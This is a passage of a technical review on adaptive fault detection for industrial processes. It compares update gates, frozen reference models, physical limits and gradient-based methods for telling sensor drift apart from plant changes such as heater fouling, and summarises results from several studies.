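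Two methods from 2026 again judge individual samples but use more information than the size of one residual. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, classify data from a gearbox and a motor as healthy or as one of three machine faults. A frozen copy of the original model labels each new sample, and a second copy learns from those labels.

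A sample may update the second copy only if it passes two tests. First, the frozen copy must give the sample's label a probability above 0.9. Second, the frozen copy calculates a number that reflects both the load on the machine and the type of fault, and this number must be within 0.05 of its average over the previous 50 samples.

The method classified 91.8% of the gearbox samples correctly, compared with 81.5% for a fixed model, and 90.7% of the motor samples, compared with 81.0%. About half of the improvement on the gearbox came from better training before deployment, which alone gave 86.8%. Adding updates raised this to 90.3% with only the probability test and 91.0% with only the consistency test.

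The consistency test offers little protection against a lasting fault, because the average includes rejected samples. If a fault shifts the number by 0.2, new samples pass the test again once 38 of the previous 50 were taken after the shift. This takes about a twentieth of a second in the experiments, where samples started 1.25 milliseconds apart. Liu and colleagues present the short lag as useful because it restricts updates during a transition and then lets them resume.

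The frozen copy is a more durable safeguard because its labels do not drift with the updates. But it can only label data as healthy or as one of the three machine faults. If a faulty vibration sensor produces a signal resembling gear wear, the frozen copy may confidently label it as wear, and the second copy then learns from the wrong label. Liu and colleagues leave the detection of unknown faults to future work.

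*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also uses samples that look clearly abnormal. The method updates an autoencoder to reduce its error on samples that look clearly normal and increase its error on those that look clearly abnormal, ignoring the samples in between. This is meant to stop the model from learning to reproduce anomalies, but it makes a wrong decision more harmful. If a new normal state looks clearly abnormal, the updates train the model to keep rejecting it.

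They tested the method on 15 public datasets, most of them medical. To simulate new normal states, they trained on one cluster of normal samples and put the other clusters in the test data. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector ranks more of the anomalies above the normal samples. Their method averaged 0.639, while the best of the 15 other methods averaged 0.607. Results varied widely, from 0.777 on thyroid data, against 0.620 for the next best method, to only 0.096 on handwritten digits, against 0.558 for the best method. The method goes through the whole test set several times before giving final scores, so it could not be used in a plant that needs an immediate alarm.

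### A gate that admits only normal samples

These methods might work better with a more accurate gate. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a perfect gate would help. It used nine families of benchmark data from water treatment, spacecraft, computer servers and other systems. Every time point in the data is labeled normal or anomalous.

The study compared three versions of the same autoencoder. The first stayed frozen. The second had a practical gate, which let the model update only on points whose reconstruction error was below the 95th percentile of the errors on earlier validation data. The third had an ideal gate, which used the benchmark's labels to admit all the normal points and no others. No real plant could use the ideal gate, because it requires knowing in advance which points are normal.

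Four optimiser configurations and five random seeds for each data family gave 180 settings. Mao and colleagues counted updating as a clear gain if it raised the area under the precision–recall curve by more than half a percentage point over the frozen version.

| Practical gate | Ideal gate | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gain | Clear gain | 27 |
| No clear gain | Clear gain | 63 |
| No clear gain | No clear gain | 90 |
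| Clear gain | No clear gain | 0 |

The ideal gate gave a clear gain in 90 of the 180 settings. It fixed 63 of the practical gate's 153 failures, or 41%. In 75 settings, the model with the ideal gate scored lower than the frozen model, so updating only on normal data made detection worse.

The ideal gate's effect depended strongly on the dataset. It raised the score by an average of 45 percentage points on GECCO, a water-quality dataset, and by 12 points on SWAT, which comes from a water treatment testbed. It lowered the score by an average of 9 points on Daphnet, which comes from wearable sensors on people with Parkinson's disease, and hardly changed it on both spacecraft datasets.

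In all 180 settings, the updates reduced the reconstruction error on the normal points they used, so poor training does not explain the failures. Detection depends on anomalies having larger errors than normal points, and an update on normal points also changes how the network reconstructs anomalies. Suppose an unusual but normal point has an error of 1.0 and a subtle anomaly has an error of 1.2. If updating lowers these to 0.6 and 0.5, the network reconstructs both points better, but the anomaly now has the smaller error.

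Mao and colleagues also tested a more selective gate, modelled on a recent method called CANDI, which updates the model only on stretches of data that the detector has probably flagged by mistake. It gave a clear gain in 7 of 45 settings. Removing every stretch that contained an anomaly raised this to only 8, whereas updating on every fully normal stretch raised it to 25. In this test, leaving out normal data hurt performance more than letting in anomalies did. The digester model had a similar problem when it excluded all outliers.

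The proportions are uncertain because the 180 settings come from only nine data families. The 95% confidence interval for the share of settings in which neither gate gave a clear gain runs from 19% to 81%. But failures that the ideal gate fixed and failures that it did not fix also both appeared with two other types of network. All of these networks detect anomalies by reconstruction error, so models that forecast readings may behave differently.

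For a plant, these results mean that better gating can help but cannot make updating safe on its own. Even the ideal gate depended on accurate labels, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may miss subtle anomalies. If a thermometer drifted slowly and nobody noticed, its readings would be labeled "normal" and the ideal gate would admit them.

### Using independent evidence to open the gate

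A gate can separate plant drift from a sensor fault only if it uses information that differs between them. In *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection*, Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues (2016) update the means, standard deviations, components and alarm limits of a principal component model when the false alarm rate rises and the plant is known, from information outside the model, to be free of faults. This avoids the deadlock in the digester model, because a large error no longer blocks an update if engineers know that the plant and its instruments are sound. But the method depends on how they know this. A check against a reference thermometer would rule out a drifting thermometer, but an operator's impression that the heater is running normally would not.

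An energy balance can provide similar evidence continuously. Suppose the heater's model may update only while the heat given up by the steam and the heat taken up by the liquid agree to within 1,000 kJ a minute, averaged over a day. With the figures used earlier, a 1 °C error in the outlet temperature produces an imbalance of that size. Fouling lowers both amounts of heat equally, so the model keeps updating and follows the change. If the thermometer drifts low by 1 °C every 20 days, the imbalance reaches the limit after about 20 days and the updates stop.

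By then the model has learned an error of about 1 °C, but it learns no further error. A gate based on the model's own residual would have stayed open, because the model would have kept adjusting to the drift. As before, the balance must include accurate measurements of the uncondensed steam. Otherwise fouling would also close the gate, just when the model should update.

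## Limiting how fast and how far the model may change

Engineers can also limit how fast and how far the model changes, so that a fault that gets past the update gate can still be detected. The textbook chapter *Monitoring multivariate time-varying processes* treats it as a basic requirement that a monitoring model still detect abnormal behaviour after it has adapted.

### Judging today's reading by an older model

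The simplest restriction is to keep recent data out of the model. Suppose the heater's monitor predicts today's gap between the thermometer and the formula as the average of L earlier gaps, the newest of which is N samples old. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) calls N the delay. If the gap grows by r at every sample, the readings in the average are N + (L − 1)/2 samples old on average, so the residual is

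e = r(N + (L − 1)/2).

With L = 100, increasing N from 1 to 500 raises the residual from 50.5r to 549.5r. At one reading a minute and an alarm limit of 1.5 °C, the slowest ramp that triggers the alarm falls from 43 °C a day to 3.9 °C a day. With N = 500, a sudden 5 °C bias keeps the alarm on for nine and a half hours instead of 70 minutes, because no faulty reading enters the average for the first 500 minutes.

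Wang and colleagues added this delay to moving-window PCA in 2005 and found that it improved detection of slowly developing drifts. The delay applies to the means, standard deviations and correlations, so a new fault cannot inflate any of them for the first N samples.

The delay magnifies genuine plant drift by the same factor, so it also causes more false alarms. If engineers widen the alarm limit elevenfold to stop them, they lose everything they gained. The delay does help against random wandering in the plant. If the true temperature takes small independent steps up and down, the typical residual they cause grows only about fourfold when N goes from 1 to 500. A steady ramp therefore stands out better, but fouling often causes a steady ramp too.

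For the thermometer that drifts by 1 °C in 20 days, a delay of 500 minutes is far too short. The residual reaches 1.5 °C only if the delay is about 30 days. But the monitor is then always a month out of date, so if a cleaning raises the outlet temperature by 2 °C, the alarm stays on for a month.

Updating the model less often is not quite the same as limiting how fast it may change. If engineers move the averaging window once every 500 minutes, the residual on a ramp climbs from 50.5r to 549.5r and drops back at the next update. An alarm caused by a drifting thermometer would come and go with the update schedule, and operators might well suspect the software.

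### A frozen reference beside the adaptive model

The plant does not have to run on the outdated model. Engineers can use the adaptive model for control and keep a frozen copy, the reference model, only for comparison. In the heater example, the frozen model predicts f and the adaptive one predicts f + c, where c is the running correction. The distance between the two predictions is therefore c, and

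y − f = e + c.

The frozen model's residual is the sum of the adaptive model's residual, e, and the difference between the two models' predictions, c. The drift of 1 °C every 20 days hardly shows in e, but c reaches −1.5 °C after 30 days, so an alarm on c would detect it.

For a neural network, the distance between the two sets of weights is a poor measure, because very different weights can give nearly the same predictions. It is better to compare the two copies' predictions at a fixed set of stored operating points. Their differences may even hint at the cause. If the heater's model can adjust both θ and an offset, and the steam flow has varied enough, fouling lowers the predictions in proportion to the flow, while a thermometer bias lowers them all equally. (Engineers can also compute gradients at the frozen copy, which is a separate test.)

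Even when the model is frozen, an alarm can miss problems if its statistics keep adapting. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, kept the detector fixed and updated only the mean and covariance used as a reference for the residuals. In some cases attacks stopped standing out from normal operation, even though the method paused the updates while alarms were elevated.

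A frozen reference also becomes outdated. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence against attacks on industrial control systems, relies on a digital twin that needs retraining once equipment wear has shifted the plant by about 15%. The paper estimates that this takes two to four days of fine-tuning on recent logs, but did not measure it. If a sensor has drifted by then, those logs contain its error. One of the paper's checks for falsified data would not catch this error, because it responds only to errors that start abruptly and leaves gradual drift to maintenance.

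The best time to renew the heater's reference is therefore just after a technician has checked the thermometer. If the check is accurate to 0.3 °C, the new reference starts with a hidden error of at most 0.3 °C. Renewing the reference every month without a check would reset c to zero just as the drift reached the alarm limit, and the next month's drift would be measured from a baseline that was already wrong.

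### Limits taken from physics

Fouling can make a heater worse but never better, so the model has no good reason to raise θ above its clean value. Simon and Simon (2003), in *Kalman Filtering With Inequality Constraints for Turbofan Engine Health Estimation*, built the same kind of knowledge into a filter for aircraft engines, whose health never improves without maintenance. They simulated an engine with 12 sensors and eight health parameters. At each step, an ordinary Kalman filter produces an estimate x̂, and an optimiser then finds the nearest estimate x̃ that respects the limits:

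minimise (x̃ − x̂)ᵀW(x̃ − x̂) subject to Dx̃ ≤ d.

The matrix D and vector d express the limits, and W sets how heavily to weigh a change in each parameter. If W is the identity matrix and the true state is within the limits, the constrained estimate is never further from the truth than the ordinary one. Simon and Simon also tried a soft limit, which penalizes rapid changes without forbidding them. Both kinds of limit reduced the ordinary filter's average error, which was already below 0.2%.

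The limit θ ≤ 2 on the heater exposes only sensor faults that look like an improvement, as do the one-way limits in Kobayashi and Simon's engine baseline. Suppose the heater is clean and its thermometer drifts high by 1 °C every 20 days. Without the limit, the model would raise θ to 2.1 after 40 days. The limit holds θ at 2, so the whole error stays in the residual and the alarm sounds after 30 days.

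The limit also loosens as the heater ages. Once fouling has lowered θ to 1.8, a thermometer can read 4 °C high at 20 kg of steam a minute before the estimate returns to 2. A stricter rule that forbids any rise in θ would remove this slack, but θ would then creep downwards in a healthy plant, because each estimate pushed down by noise would become the new ceiling. If fouling and upward sensor drift proceed at the same rate, they cancel in the reading, and even the frozen model has no residual.

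Simon and Simon warn that some engine faults abruptly shift the estimates in a way that may look like an improvement, and that a real monitoring system needs extra logic to detect these faults. Silently cutting the estimate off at its limit would throw away a useful warning.

When operators clean the heater, they have to lift any limit on upward changes in the estimate of θ, because it is expected to jump. The size of the jump helps distinguish fouling from thermometer bias, since cleaning removes only the fouling. Suppose the estimate was 1.8 before the cleaning and rises only to 1.9, although an inspection finds no deposits left. At 20 kg a minute, the measured heating is still 2 °C less than expected from a clean heater, so a biased thermometer is now the most likely cause.

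Engineers can also limit the speed of the correction. Suppose they judge that fouling never changes the outlet temperature by more than 0.1 °C a day, and they limit c to that rate. Ignoring noise, a sudden 5 °C bias then keeps the alarm on for 35 days instead of one hour. A thermometer that drifts by 0.2 °C a day leaves a residual that grows by 0.1 °C a day and triggers the alarm after 15 days. Without the limit, the residual would level off at 0.007 °C. But the correction still keeps up with the familiar drift of 1 °C in 20 days, which is only 0.05 °C a day.

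A cap on the total correction limits the hidden error however slowly it develops. If c may not exceed 3 °C in either direction, the error raises an alarm if it exceeds 4.5 °C. The drift of 1 °C in 20 days reaches that point after 90 days, as does fouling at the same rate.

### One adjustable offset on ship motors

*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2025) limits adaptation to a single kind of change. The study used 162 years of minute-by-minute data from 45 electric propulsion motors on 15 ships. Six thermometers in each motor measure the temperature of the stator windings, the motor's stationary coils. For each motor, Tveten and Stakkeland trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict these temperatures from power, speed, torque and cooling conditions. Readings far above the prediction suggest overheating.

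On several ships, the measured temperatures suddenly shifted. In one example, the residuals moved from around zero to around −7 °C and stayed there. The cause was maintenance that had changed how the motors were cooled. A downward shift like this can hide overheating, and an upward one causes false alarms.

Tveten and Stakkeland subtracted an estimated offset from the residuals instead of retraining the trees. Their continuous version averages past residuals with a half-life of eight hours and ignores the latest four hours. They chose that lag because a real overheating fault had taken about two hours to destroy a motor, so the offset should not have time to absorb such a fault. An on-demand version changes the offset only after detecting a shift that has lasted at least a day. It scores a possible shift by multiplying the average residual since the shift began by the square root of the number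 of samples. A shift of 7 °C lasting one day therefore scores the same as one of 2.6 °C lasting a week.

They tested both versions by adding 1,000 simulated faults to the data in each of three scenarios. In each fault, the temperature at one sensor rose by 0.62 °C a minute towards 145 °C, where the motor fails. All the real shifts were downward, so they reversed them to create the upward scenario. They used earlier data to set the alarm limits to allow about one false alarm per 11 years of operation.

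| Shift in normal temperature | Method | False alarms | Faults detected | Median warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | No adaptation | 189 | 93.6% | 49 minutes |
| Upward | Continuous offset | 4 | 89.5% | 42 minutes |
| None | No adaptation | 13 | 93.3% | 49 minutes |
| None | Continuous offset | 4 | 94.2% | 49 minutes |
| Downward | No adaptation | 4 | 93.1% | 48 minutes |
| Downward | Continuous offset | 4 | 97.0% | 56 minutes |
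| Any | Fixed limit of 130 °C | 0–1 | 100% | 15 minutes |

After an upward shift, the offset removed nearly all the false alarms but missed more faults, because it moved the residuals further from the alarm limit. After a downward shift, it found more faults and found them earlier. The on-demand version detected almost the same share of faults in every scenario, with nine or ten false alarms. The fixed limit of 130 °C caught every fault, but late. Tveten and Stakkeland point out that nobody could have set it that low without detailed knowledge of the motors' history.

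The method relies on faults developing quickly. Its alarm triggers only when the residual reaches 15 °C, and the lag and half-life together make the continuous offset trail a steady ramp by about 930 minutes. A temperature that rises steadily by less than 0.016 °C a minute, or about 23 °C a day, therefore never triggers the alarm. The simulated faults rose nearly 40 times faster. The fixed limit would still catch slow overheating because it applies to the raw temperature.

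Neither alarm would catch a winding thermometer that drifts low. The residual becomes negative, which doesn't trigger the overheating alarm, and the raw reading moves away from the fixed limit. The offset then adjusts to the error, as it did to the change in cooling. A thermometer that suddenly reads high would set off the overheating alarm, because each simulated hot spot also raised only one sensor's reading.

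An offset has the same form as a constant sensor bias, which makes it an awkward choice for a plant whose instruments are in doubt. Suppose the heater's model learns an offset of −2 °C at 20 kg of steam a minute, and the flow then falls to 15. If the thermometer has a bias of −2 °C, the corrected prediction of 28 °C still matches the reading. If the heater has instead fouled to θ = 1.9, the true rise is 28.5 °C, so the prediction is 0.5 °C too low. A model that may change only θ can follow fouling at every flow, but a sensor bias leaves it with a residual of −0.5 °C after the same change in flow, at least until it adapts again.

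### ROAM, a correction outside the soft sensor

ROAM, the system that Zong and colleagues built for certified soft sensors, also leaves the original model frozen and corrects its output from outside. It allows five kinds of correction, compared with one for the ship motors. Two correct for measurement errors, either a fixed bias or a wrong scale. The other three correct for changes in the process: a hidden change in load, a change in how quickly the process responds, and a change in the relation between the soft sensor's internal state and its output.

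ROAM divides operation into intervals that begin at events such as maintenance or a change of operating conditions. At the start of each interval, a large language model reads the shift logs, maintenance records and some early process signals. It then outputs a direction, a strength and a confidence for each of five kinds of correction. The direction multiplied by the strength is the starting estimate, and low confidence widens the uncertainty around it. The language model is not used again until the next interval. In the meantime, a Kalman filter revises the estimates as process signals and delayed measurements of the target quantity arrive.

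The corrected output is

ŷ = ŷ₀ + γ₁α₁c₁ + γ₂α₂c₂,

where ŷ₀ is the frozen model's estimate, c₁ is the correction for measurement errors and c₂ the correction for process changes. Each α is close to zero when the estimates behind its correction are small compared with their uncertainty. If two pieces of evidence point in opposite directions, they tend to cancel, and α then shrinks what remains of the correction. Each γ falls as the uncertainty grows or as the estimates move away from the patterns in the training data. A separate score for suspicious measurements reduces γ₁ further, by at most half. When all the factors approach zero, the output returns to the frozen model's estimate. The formula has no fixed maximum correction, so the protection depends on these factors working as intended.

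Zong and colleagues tested ROAM in an environment based on a 50-metre thickener in Nanjing, a settling tank that removes water from mine waste. The soft sensor estimates the concentration of the slurry leaving the bottom of the tank. They trained seven types of model on normal operation only. For plant changes that barely showed in the input signals, such as a loss of discharge efficiency, ROAM reduced the average error by 18–21%, depending on the model. For measurement problems (a biased pressure sensor, a wrongly scaled flow reading and a delayed pressure signal), it reduced the error by 20–26% in five models and increased it by 7% and 16% in the other two, though the 16% increase was on a very small error. In simulated penicillin production, ROAM reduced the error in runs with faults by 7–25%.

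They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the average error, multiplied by 1,000, for a small recurrent network on the thickener.

| Version | Hidden plant changes | Visible load changes | Measurement problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen soft sensor | 22.96 | 0.67 | 2.34 |
| Full ROAM | 18.33 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| ROAM without the language model's judgements | 18.47 | 0.56 | 1.86 |
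| ROAM without the γ factors and suspicion score | 5.31 | 0.73 | 1.73 |

The logs and maintenance records added surprisingly little, since about 97% of the improvement on hidden plant changes remained without the language model. The safeguards limited the improvement much more. Without them, the error on hidden changes fell by 77% instead of 20%, but the error on visible load changes rose above that of the frozen model.

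The scores measure how accurate the estimates were, not whether ROAM identified the right cause. A correction for a change in load could cancel the effect of a biased pressure sensor and still improve the score. As with the Dow soft sensor, the correction will also tend to follow any drift in the laboratory's instrument. Operators can at least see this happening, because ROAM can log every correction and they can compare the corrected estimate with the frozen one.

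### What each limit leaves visible

The next table shows the limits applied to the heater, with a 1.5 °C alarm limit, one reading a minute and no noise. The thermometer reads low in both faults. The correction has a gain of 0.02 unless noted otherwise.

| Design | Drift of 1 °C every 20 days | Sudden 5 °C bias | Real plant change it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running correction with no further limit | No alarm | Alarm for 1 hour | Rapid changes, briefly |
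| Moving average, 500-minute delay | No alarm | Alarm for 9.5 hours | Any change in the past 500 minutes |
| Moving average, 60-day delay | Alarm after 30 days | Alarm for 60 days | Steady fouling; recovery after cleaning |
| Frozen reference, alarm on distance | Alarm after 30 days | Alarm until renewal | Steady fouling sets off the same alarm |
| θ at most 2 | No alarm | Alarm for 1 hour | An upgrade that improves the heater |
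| Correction moves at most 0.1 °C a day | No alarm | Alarm for 35 days | Sudden loss of heating surface |
| Correction of at most 3 °C | Alarm after 90 days | Alarm until repair | Fouling that costs more than 3 °C |
| Offset with the ship motors' lag and half-life | No alarm | Alarm for 18 hours | Fouling when the steam flow varies |

Every design that catches the slow drift raises the same alarm for fouling at the same rate. Only the limit on θ treats drift and fouling differently, and it helps only when the thermometer reads high. ROAM is hard to place in the table because what it leaves visible depends on how it divides the error among its five corrections. An alarm on its total correction would behave much like the alarm on a frozen reference.

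The frozen reference has a practical advantage over a long delay because the adaptive model can keep following the heater while the technician investigates an alarm. If the heater fouls by 1 °C every 20 days and the thermometer is sound, the distance between the two models reaches its limit once a month. Each alarm requires one comparison with a reference thermometer, after which the technician can renew the frozen model.

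## Whether the model's gradients can reveal a sensor fault

An alarm on the distance between a frozen model and an adaptive one goes off whether a thermometer is drifting or a heater is fouling. Because the distance is a single number, it doesn't distinguish between the different ways a model with several parameters can be wrong. The model's gradients show which parameters would have to change to fit the new readings, and under some conditions that is enough to tell a sensor bias from fouling.

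### Gradients with respect to parameters and inputs

A loss measures how badly the model fits one observation. For the heater, the loss is half the squared residual, L = ½e². Its gradient with respect to the parameters has one entry per parameter, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training a neural network consists largely of calculating this gradient and moving the parameters in the opposite direction.

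The score vector is the gradient of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the score vector equals the gradient of ½e² divided by −σ², so these two gradients contain the same information.

The gradient with respect to the inputs gives the rate at which the loss changes when an input reading changes and the parameters stay fixed. Each input has its own sensor, but the largest entry doesn't identify the faulty one, because for a model with one output the input gradient is always −e times the model's sensitivity to each input. Suppose a model predicts a heater's outlet temperature from the steam flow and the inlet temperature, and the prediction rises 2 °C for each extra kilogram of steam a minute and 1 °C for each extra degree at the inlet. A residual of −2 °C then gives an input gradient of (4, 2) whether the fault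 lies in the flow meter, the inlet thermometer, the outlet thermometer or the heater. The flow meter always has the larger entry, and measuring the flow in different units could reverse the ranking.

In a PCA monitor, input gradients are no better than prediction errors at identifying a faulty sensor. The gradient of the squared prediction error with respect to the readings is exactly twice the vector of prediction errors, so ranking sensors by gradient is the same as ranking them by prediction error, with the spillover described earlier. In the three-sensor example, a fouled heater would again make the steam flow meter look faulty.

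### Fouling and bias at two steam flows

The parameter gradient is more useful. Give the heater's model an offset c as well as θ, so that the predicted temperature rise is ŷ = θu + c, and start from θ = 2 and c = 0. For one reading, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = −eu, ∂L/∂c = −e.

Suppose the heater spends equal time at steam flows of 10 and 15 kg a minute. If fouling lowers θ to 1.8, the residuals are −2 and −3 °C, the gradients are (20, 2) and (45, 3), and the mean gradient is (32.5, 2.5). If the heater is clean but the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the residual is −2 °C at both flows and the mean gradient is (25, 2).

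These two vectors are only 0.2 degrees apart. The steam flow is always well above zero, so any lasting negative residual makes both entries positive, in a ratio close to the average flow. Picking the largest entry would give θ both times.

A short calculation undoes this mixing. Let x = (u, 1), and let Δ hold the true changes in θ and c. The residual then averages xᵀΔ, so the mean gradient is

g = −MΔ, where M is the mean of xxᵀ.

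Here M has rows (162.5, 12.5) and (12.5, 1), because the mean of u² is 162.5 and the mean of u is 12.5. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of M and reversing the sign recovers the changes:

Δ = −M⁻¹g.

This gives (−0.2, 0) for fouling and (0, −2) for the thermometer bias. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2022) calls this step Fisher decoupling because M/σ² is the Fisher information matrix of a linear model with Gaussian noise. The table shows the results for several faults.

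| What has changed | Mean gradient | Change in θ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater fouled to θ = 1.8 | (32.5, 2.5) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Thermometer reads 2 °C low | (25, 2) | 0 | −2 |
| Instrument that measures the rise directly reads 10% low | (32.5, 2.5) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Outlet thermometer reads 10% low, liquid enters at 20 °C | (57.5, 4.5) | −0.2 | −2 |
| Thermometer stuck, so the rise always reads 25 °C | (12.5, 0) | −2 | 25 |
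| Thermometer has extra noise that averages zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A stuck thermometer stands out because its reading no longer depends on the steam flow. Extra noise leaves the mean gradient at zero but makes individual gradients more scattered. As before, a 10% gain error in the measured rise looks exactly like fouling.

Even the clear separation between fouling and bias depends on knowing from outside the data that fouling changes θ and not c. If insulation falls off the pipe between the heater and the thermometer, and the liquid loses 2 °C there at every steam flow, the result is also (0, −2), although the thermometer is correct and the plant has changed.

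### How the separation can fail

If the steam flow never varies, M has no inverse, because its determinant equals the variance of the flow. Software often gets around this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, but the result can't distinguish fouling from sensor bias. At a constant flow of 10 and a residual of −2 °C, the result is about (−0.20, −0.02) whether the cause is fouling or bias, so an engineer who trusted it would schedule a cleaning in either case.

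An out-of-date M can also give a wrong answer. Suppose the controller holds the measured rise at 20 °C half the time and 30 °C the other half, and the thermometer reads 2 °C low. The controller raises the steam flows from 10 and 15 to 11 and 16, so the mean gradient becomes (27, 2). With M calculated from the old flows, the result is (−0.32, 2), which suggests a badly fouled heater and a thermometer that reads 2 °C high. With M calculated from the new flows, the result is the correct (0, −2). Zhang and colleagues estimate M from training data collected before the drift. On a plant under feedback control, engineers should recalculate M from the same readings as the gradient.

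Testing one parameter at a time can give strong evidence for the wrong cause. *A Kalman Filtering approach of improved precision for fault diagnosis* (2013) describes a sensitivity test that examines a chosen subset of parameters and assumes that the rest have not changed. If the heater's thermometer reads 2 °C low and an engineer tests only θ, a fall of 0.15 in θ accounts for 96% of the mean squared residual. If the heater is fouled and the engineer tests only c, a change in c also accounts for 96%. Engineers therefore have to estimate both changes together or compare how well each one fits.

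Measuring the steam flow from its average, as u − 12.5, reduces the mixing. The mean gradient is then (1.25, 2.5) for fouling and (0, 2) for bias. These are 27 degrees apart instead of 0.2, and M becomes diagonal. The offset is now the temperature rise at the average flow, which fouling also lowers, so a pure bias is indicated by the entry for θ staying at zero.

In a linear model, −M⁻¹g is exactly the parameter change an engineer would find by refitting the model to the recent readings, so the gradient contains no evidence that a refit would miss. Its practical advantages are that it takes little computation, it doesn't alter the running model, and engineers can average it over time to make a small change easier to detect.

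### Biases in inputs and in several outputs

A flow meter can also have a bias. If it reads 1 kg a minute high, the model expects 2 °C more heating than the steam provides, at every flow, and the result is again (0, −2). The same thing happens in any linear model. Let the outputs be y = Wx + c. If the input sensors have constant biases β and the output sensors have constant biases b, the readings still fit the same W, but the offsets shift by

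Δc = b − Wβ.

With one output, the offset is a single number that a bias in any sensor could have caused. With several outputs, each cause shifts the offsets in its own pattern. A bias in an output sensor shifts only that output's offset, while a bias in an input sensor shifts the offset of every output that depends on it, in proportion to the entries in its column of W.

Suppose the heater has two outlet thermometers, A and B, and a meter that measures the flow of condensate, the water that forms as the steam condenses. When the heater is clean, the condensate flow equals the steam flow.

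| Cause | Change in slopes (A, B, condensate) | Change in offsets (A, B, condensate) |
|---|---|---|
| Heater fouled to θ = 1.8 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Thermometer A reads 2 °C low | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, 0 |
| Both thermometers read 2 °C low | 0, 0, 0 | −2, −2, 0 |
| Steam flow meter reads 1 kg a minute high | 0, 0, 0 | −2, −2, −1 |
| Steam flow meter reads 11% high | −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |

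The condensate meter distinguishes a flow-meter bias from an error that both thermometers share. But a flow meter with the wrong gain still looks exactly like fouling, even with three outputs, because in both cases a tenth of the recorded steam appears to do no heating. Measuring the steam that leaves uncondensed would tell the two apart.

Curvature in the model's response helps to tell input biases from output biases. Suppose each extra kilogram of steam a minute adds 2 °C at low flow but only 1 °C at high flow. A flow meter that reads 1 kg a minute high then leaves residuals of about −2 °C at low flow and −1 °C at high flow, while a bias in the output thermometer leaves the same residual at both. The prediction's gradient with respect to an input, calculated at many operating points, gives the pattern that a bias in that input would leave in the residuals. Engineers can compare the actual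 residuals with each input's pattern, rather than picking the input with the largest gradient at one moment.

### Gradients at the current model and at a reference model

Training stops when the mean gradient is close to zero, so an adaptive model that has adjusted to a fault has almost no mean gradient left, however large the fault. Suppose the heater's thermometer drifts 1 °C lower every 20 days while a running offset correction updates c every minute with a gain of 0.02. After 40 days the thermometer reads 2 °C low, and the mean gradient is (25, 2) at the original parameters but only (0.022, 0.0017) at the current ones.

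To keep the evidence, engineers have to calculate the gradient at a reference model, using new readings and old parameters.

The current gradient for parameters that the model cannot update still contains some evidence. Suppose the model updates only its offset, and heater fouling changes the plant's θ to 1.8. The offset settles at −2.5, which leaves residuals of +0.5 °C at the lower flow and −0.5 °C at the higher. These average zero, but the mean gradient for θ is 1.25. A thermometer bias would leave that gradient at zero, because the offset absorbs the bias completely.

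Updating only θ is better for checking instruments, as the comparison with the ship motors' offset showed. With the offset frozen, a thermometer that reads 2 °C low leaves residuals of −0.46 and +0.31 °C and a mean gradient of 0.077 for the offset. This signal is small, but with thermometer noise of 0.5 °C, a least-squares fit to about 15 independent readings would put it three standard errors from zero.

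### The local approach and a fouled heat exchanger

In 1987, Benveniste, Basseville and Moustakides published the asymptotic local approach, which monitors gradients at a reference model to detect small changes in a system's parameters. *Detection of Process Model Change in PLS Based Performance Monitoring* (Kumar, Martin and Morris, 2002) applied it to partial least squares (PLS) models of a plant.

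They monitor K, the gradient of the squared error at the reference parameters, because an ordinary residual can miss a change in parameters, as the residuals of +0.5 and −0.5 °C illustrate. The mean of K is zero while the plant matches the reference and nonzero once the plant has changed. The word "local" refers to the assumption that the change shrinks as the number of observations grows, which makes the statistics manageable. Sums of K then behave like sums of independent Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance R, and a small parameter change only shifts their mean.

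The test then works as follows. For each time r at which the change may have begun, it adds up K from r to the present time n and scales the sum:

D = (K(r) + … + K(n))/√(n − r + 1)

S = DᵀR⁻¹D.

It raises an alarm if the largest S over the candidate times exceeds a limit. This is a generalized likelihood ratio test, like the one Han applied to mass balances.

Kumar and colleagues tested it on a simulated stirred reactor whose cooling system included a heat exchanger. The plant had eight process measurements and three response variables, including the reactor temperature. They built the model from 1,000 samples taken one second apart while a test signal varied the inputs. They then simulated fouling by suddenly reducing the heat exchanger's heat transfer coefficient by 5%, 10% or 20%.

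The gradient test detected all three changes with limits set at the 99.9% level. Hotelling's T² and the squared prediction error of the process measurements detected none. A version of the gradient test that uses only the process measurements, and so does not need frequent quality measurements, also detected all three.

This is good evidence that gradients can be more sensitive than the usual statistics to a change in the plant, in this case fouling. But Kumar and colleagues simulated no sensor faults, and a biased thermometer could also raise S, because S combines all the entries of K into one number. They also tested only sudden changes and left slow drift to later work. *Early warning of slight changes in systems and plants* extends the local approach to simplified models and biased estimation methods, for use in condition-based maintenance. This is useful because a plant model is never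 exactly right.

### Charts of changing coefficients

In *Process Fault Diagnosis Using Recursive Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Wang, Krüger and Irwin (2005) plot how much each coefficient of a recursive model changed in the latest update when the model raises an alarm. For recursive PCA, they plot changes in the matrix C = PPᵀ, which links every measured variable to every other. For recursive PLS, they plot changes in the regression coefficients, with one row per input and one column per output. They suggest tracing large changes along a row to that row's input and large changes down a column to that column's output.

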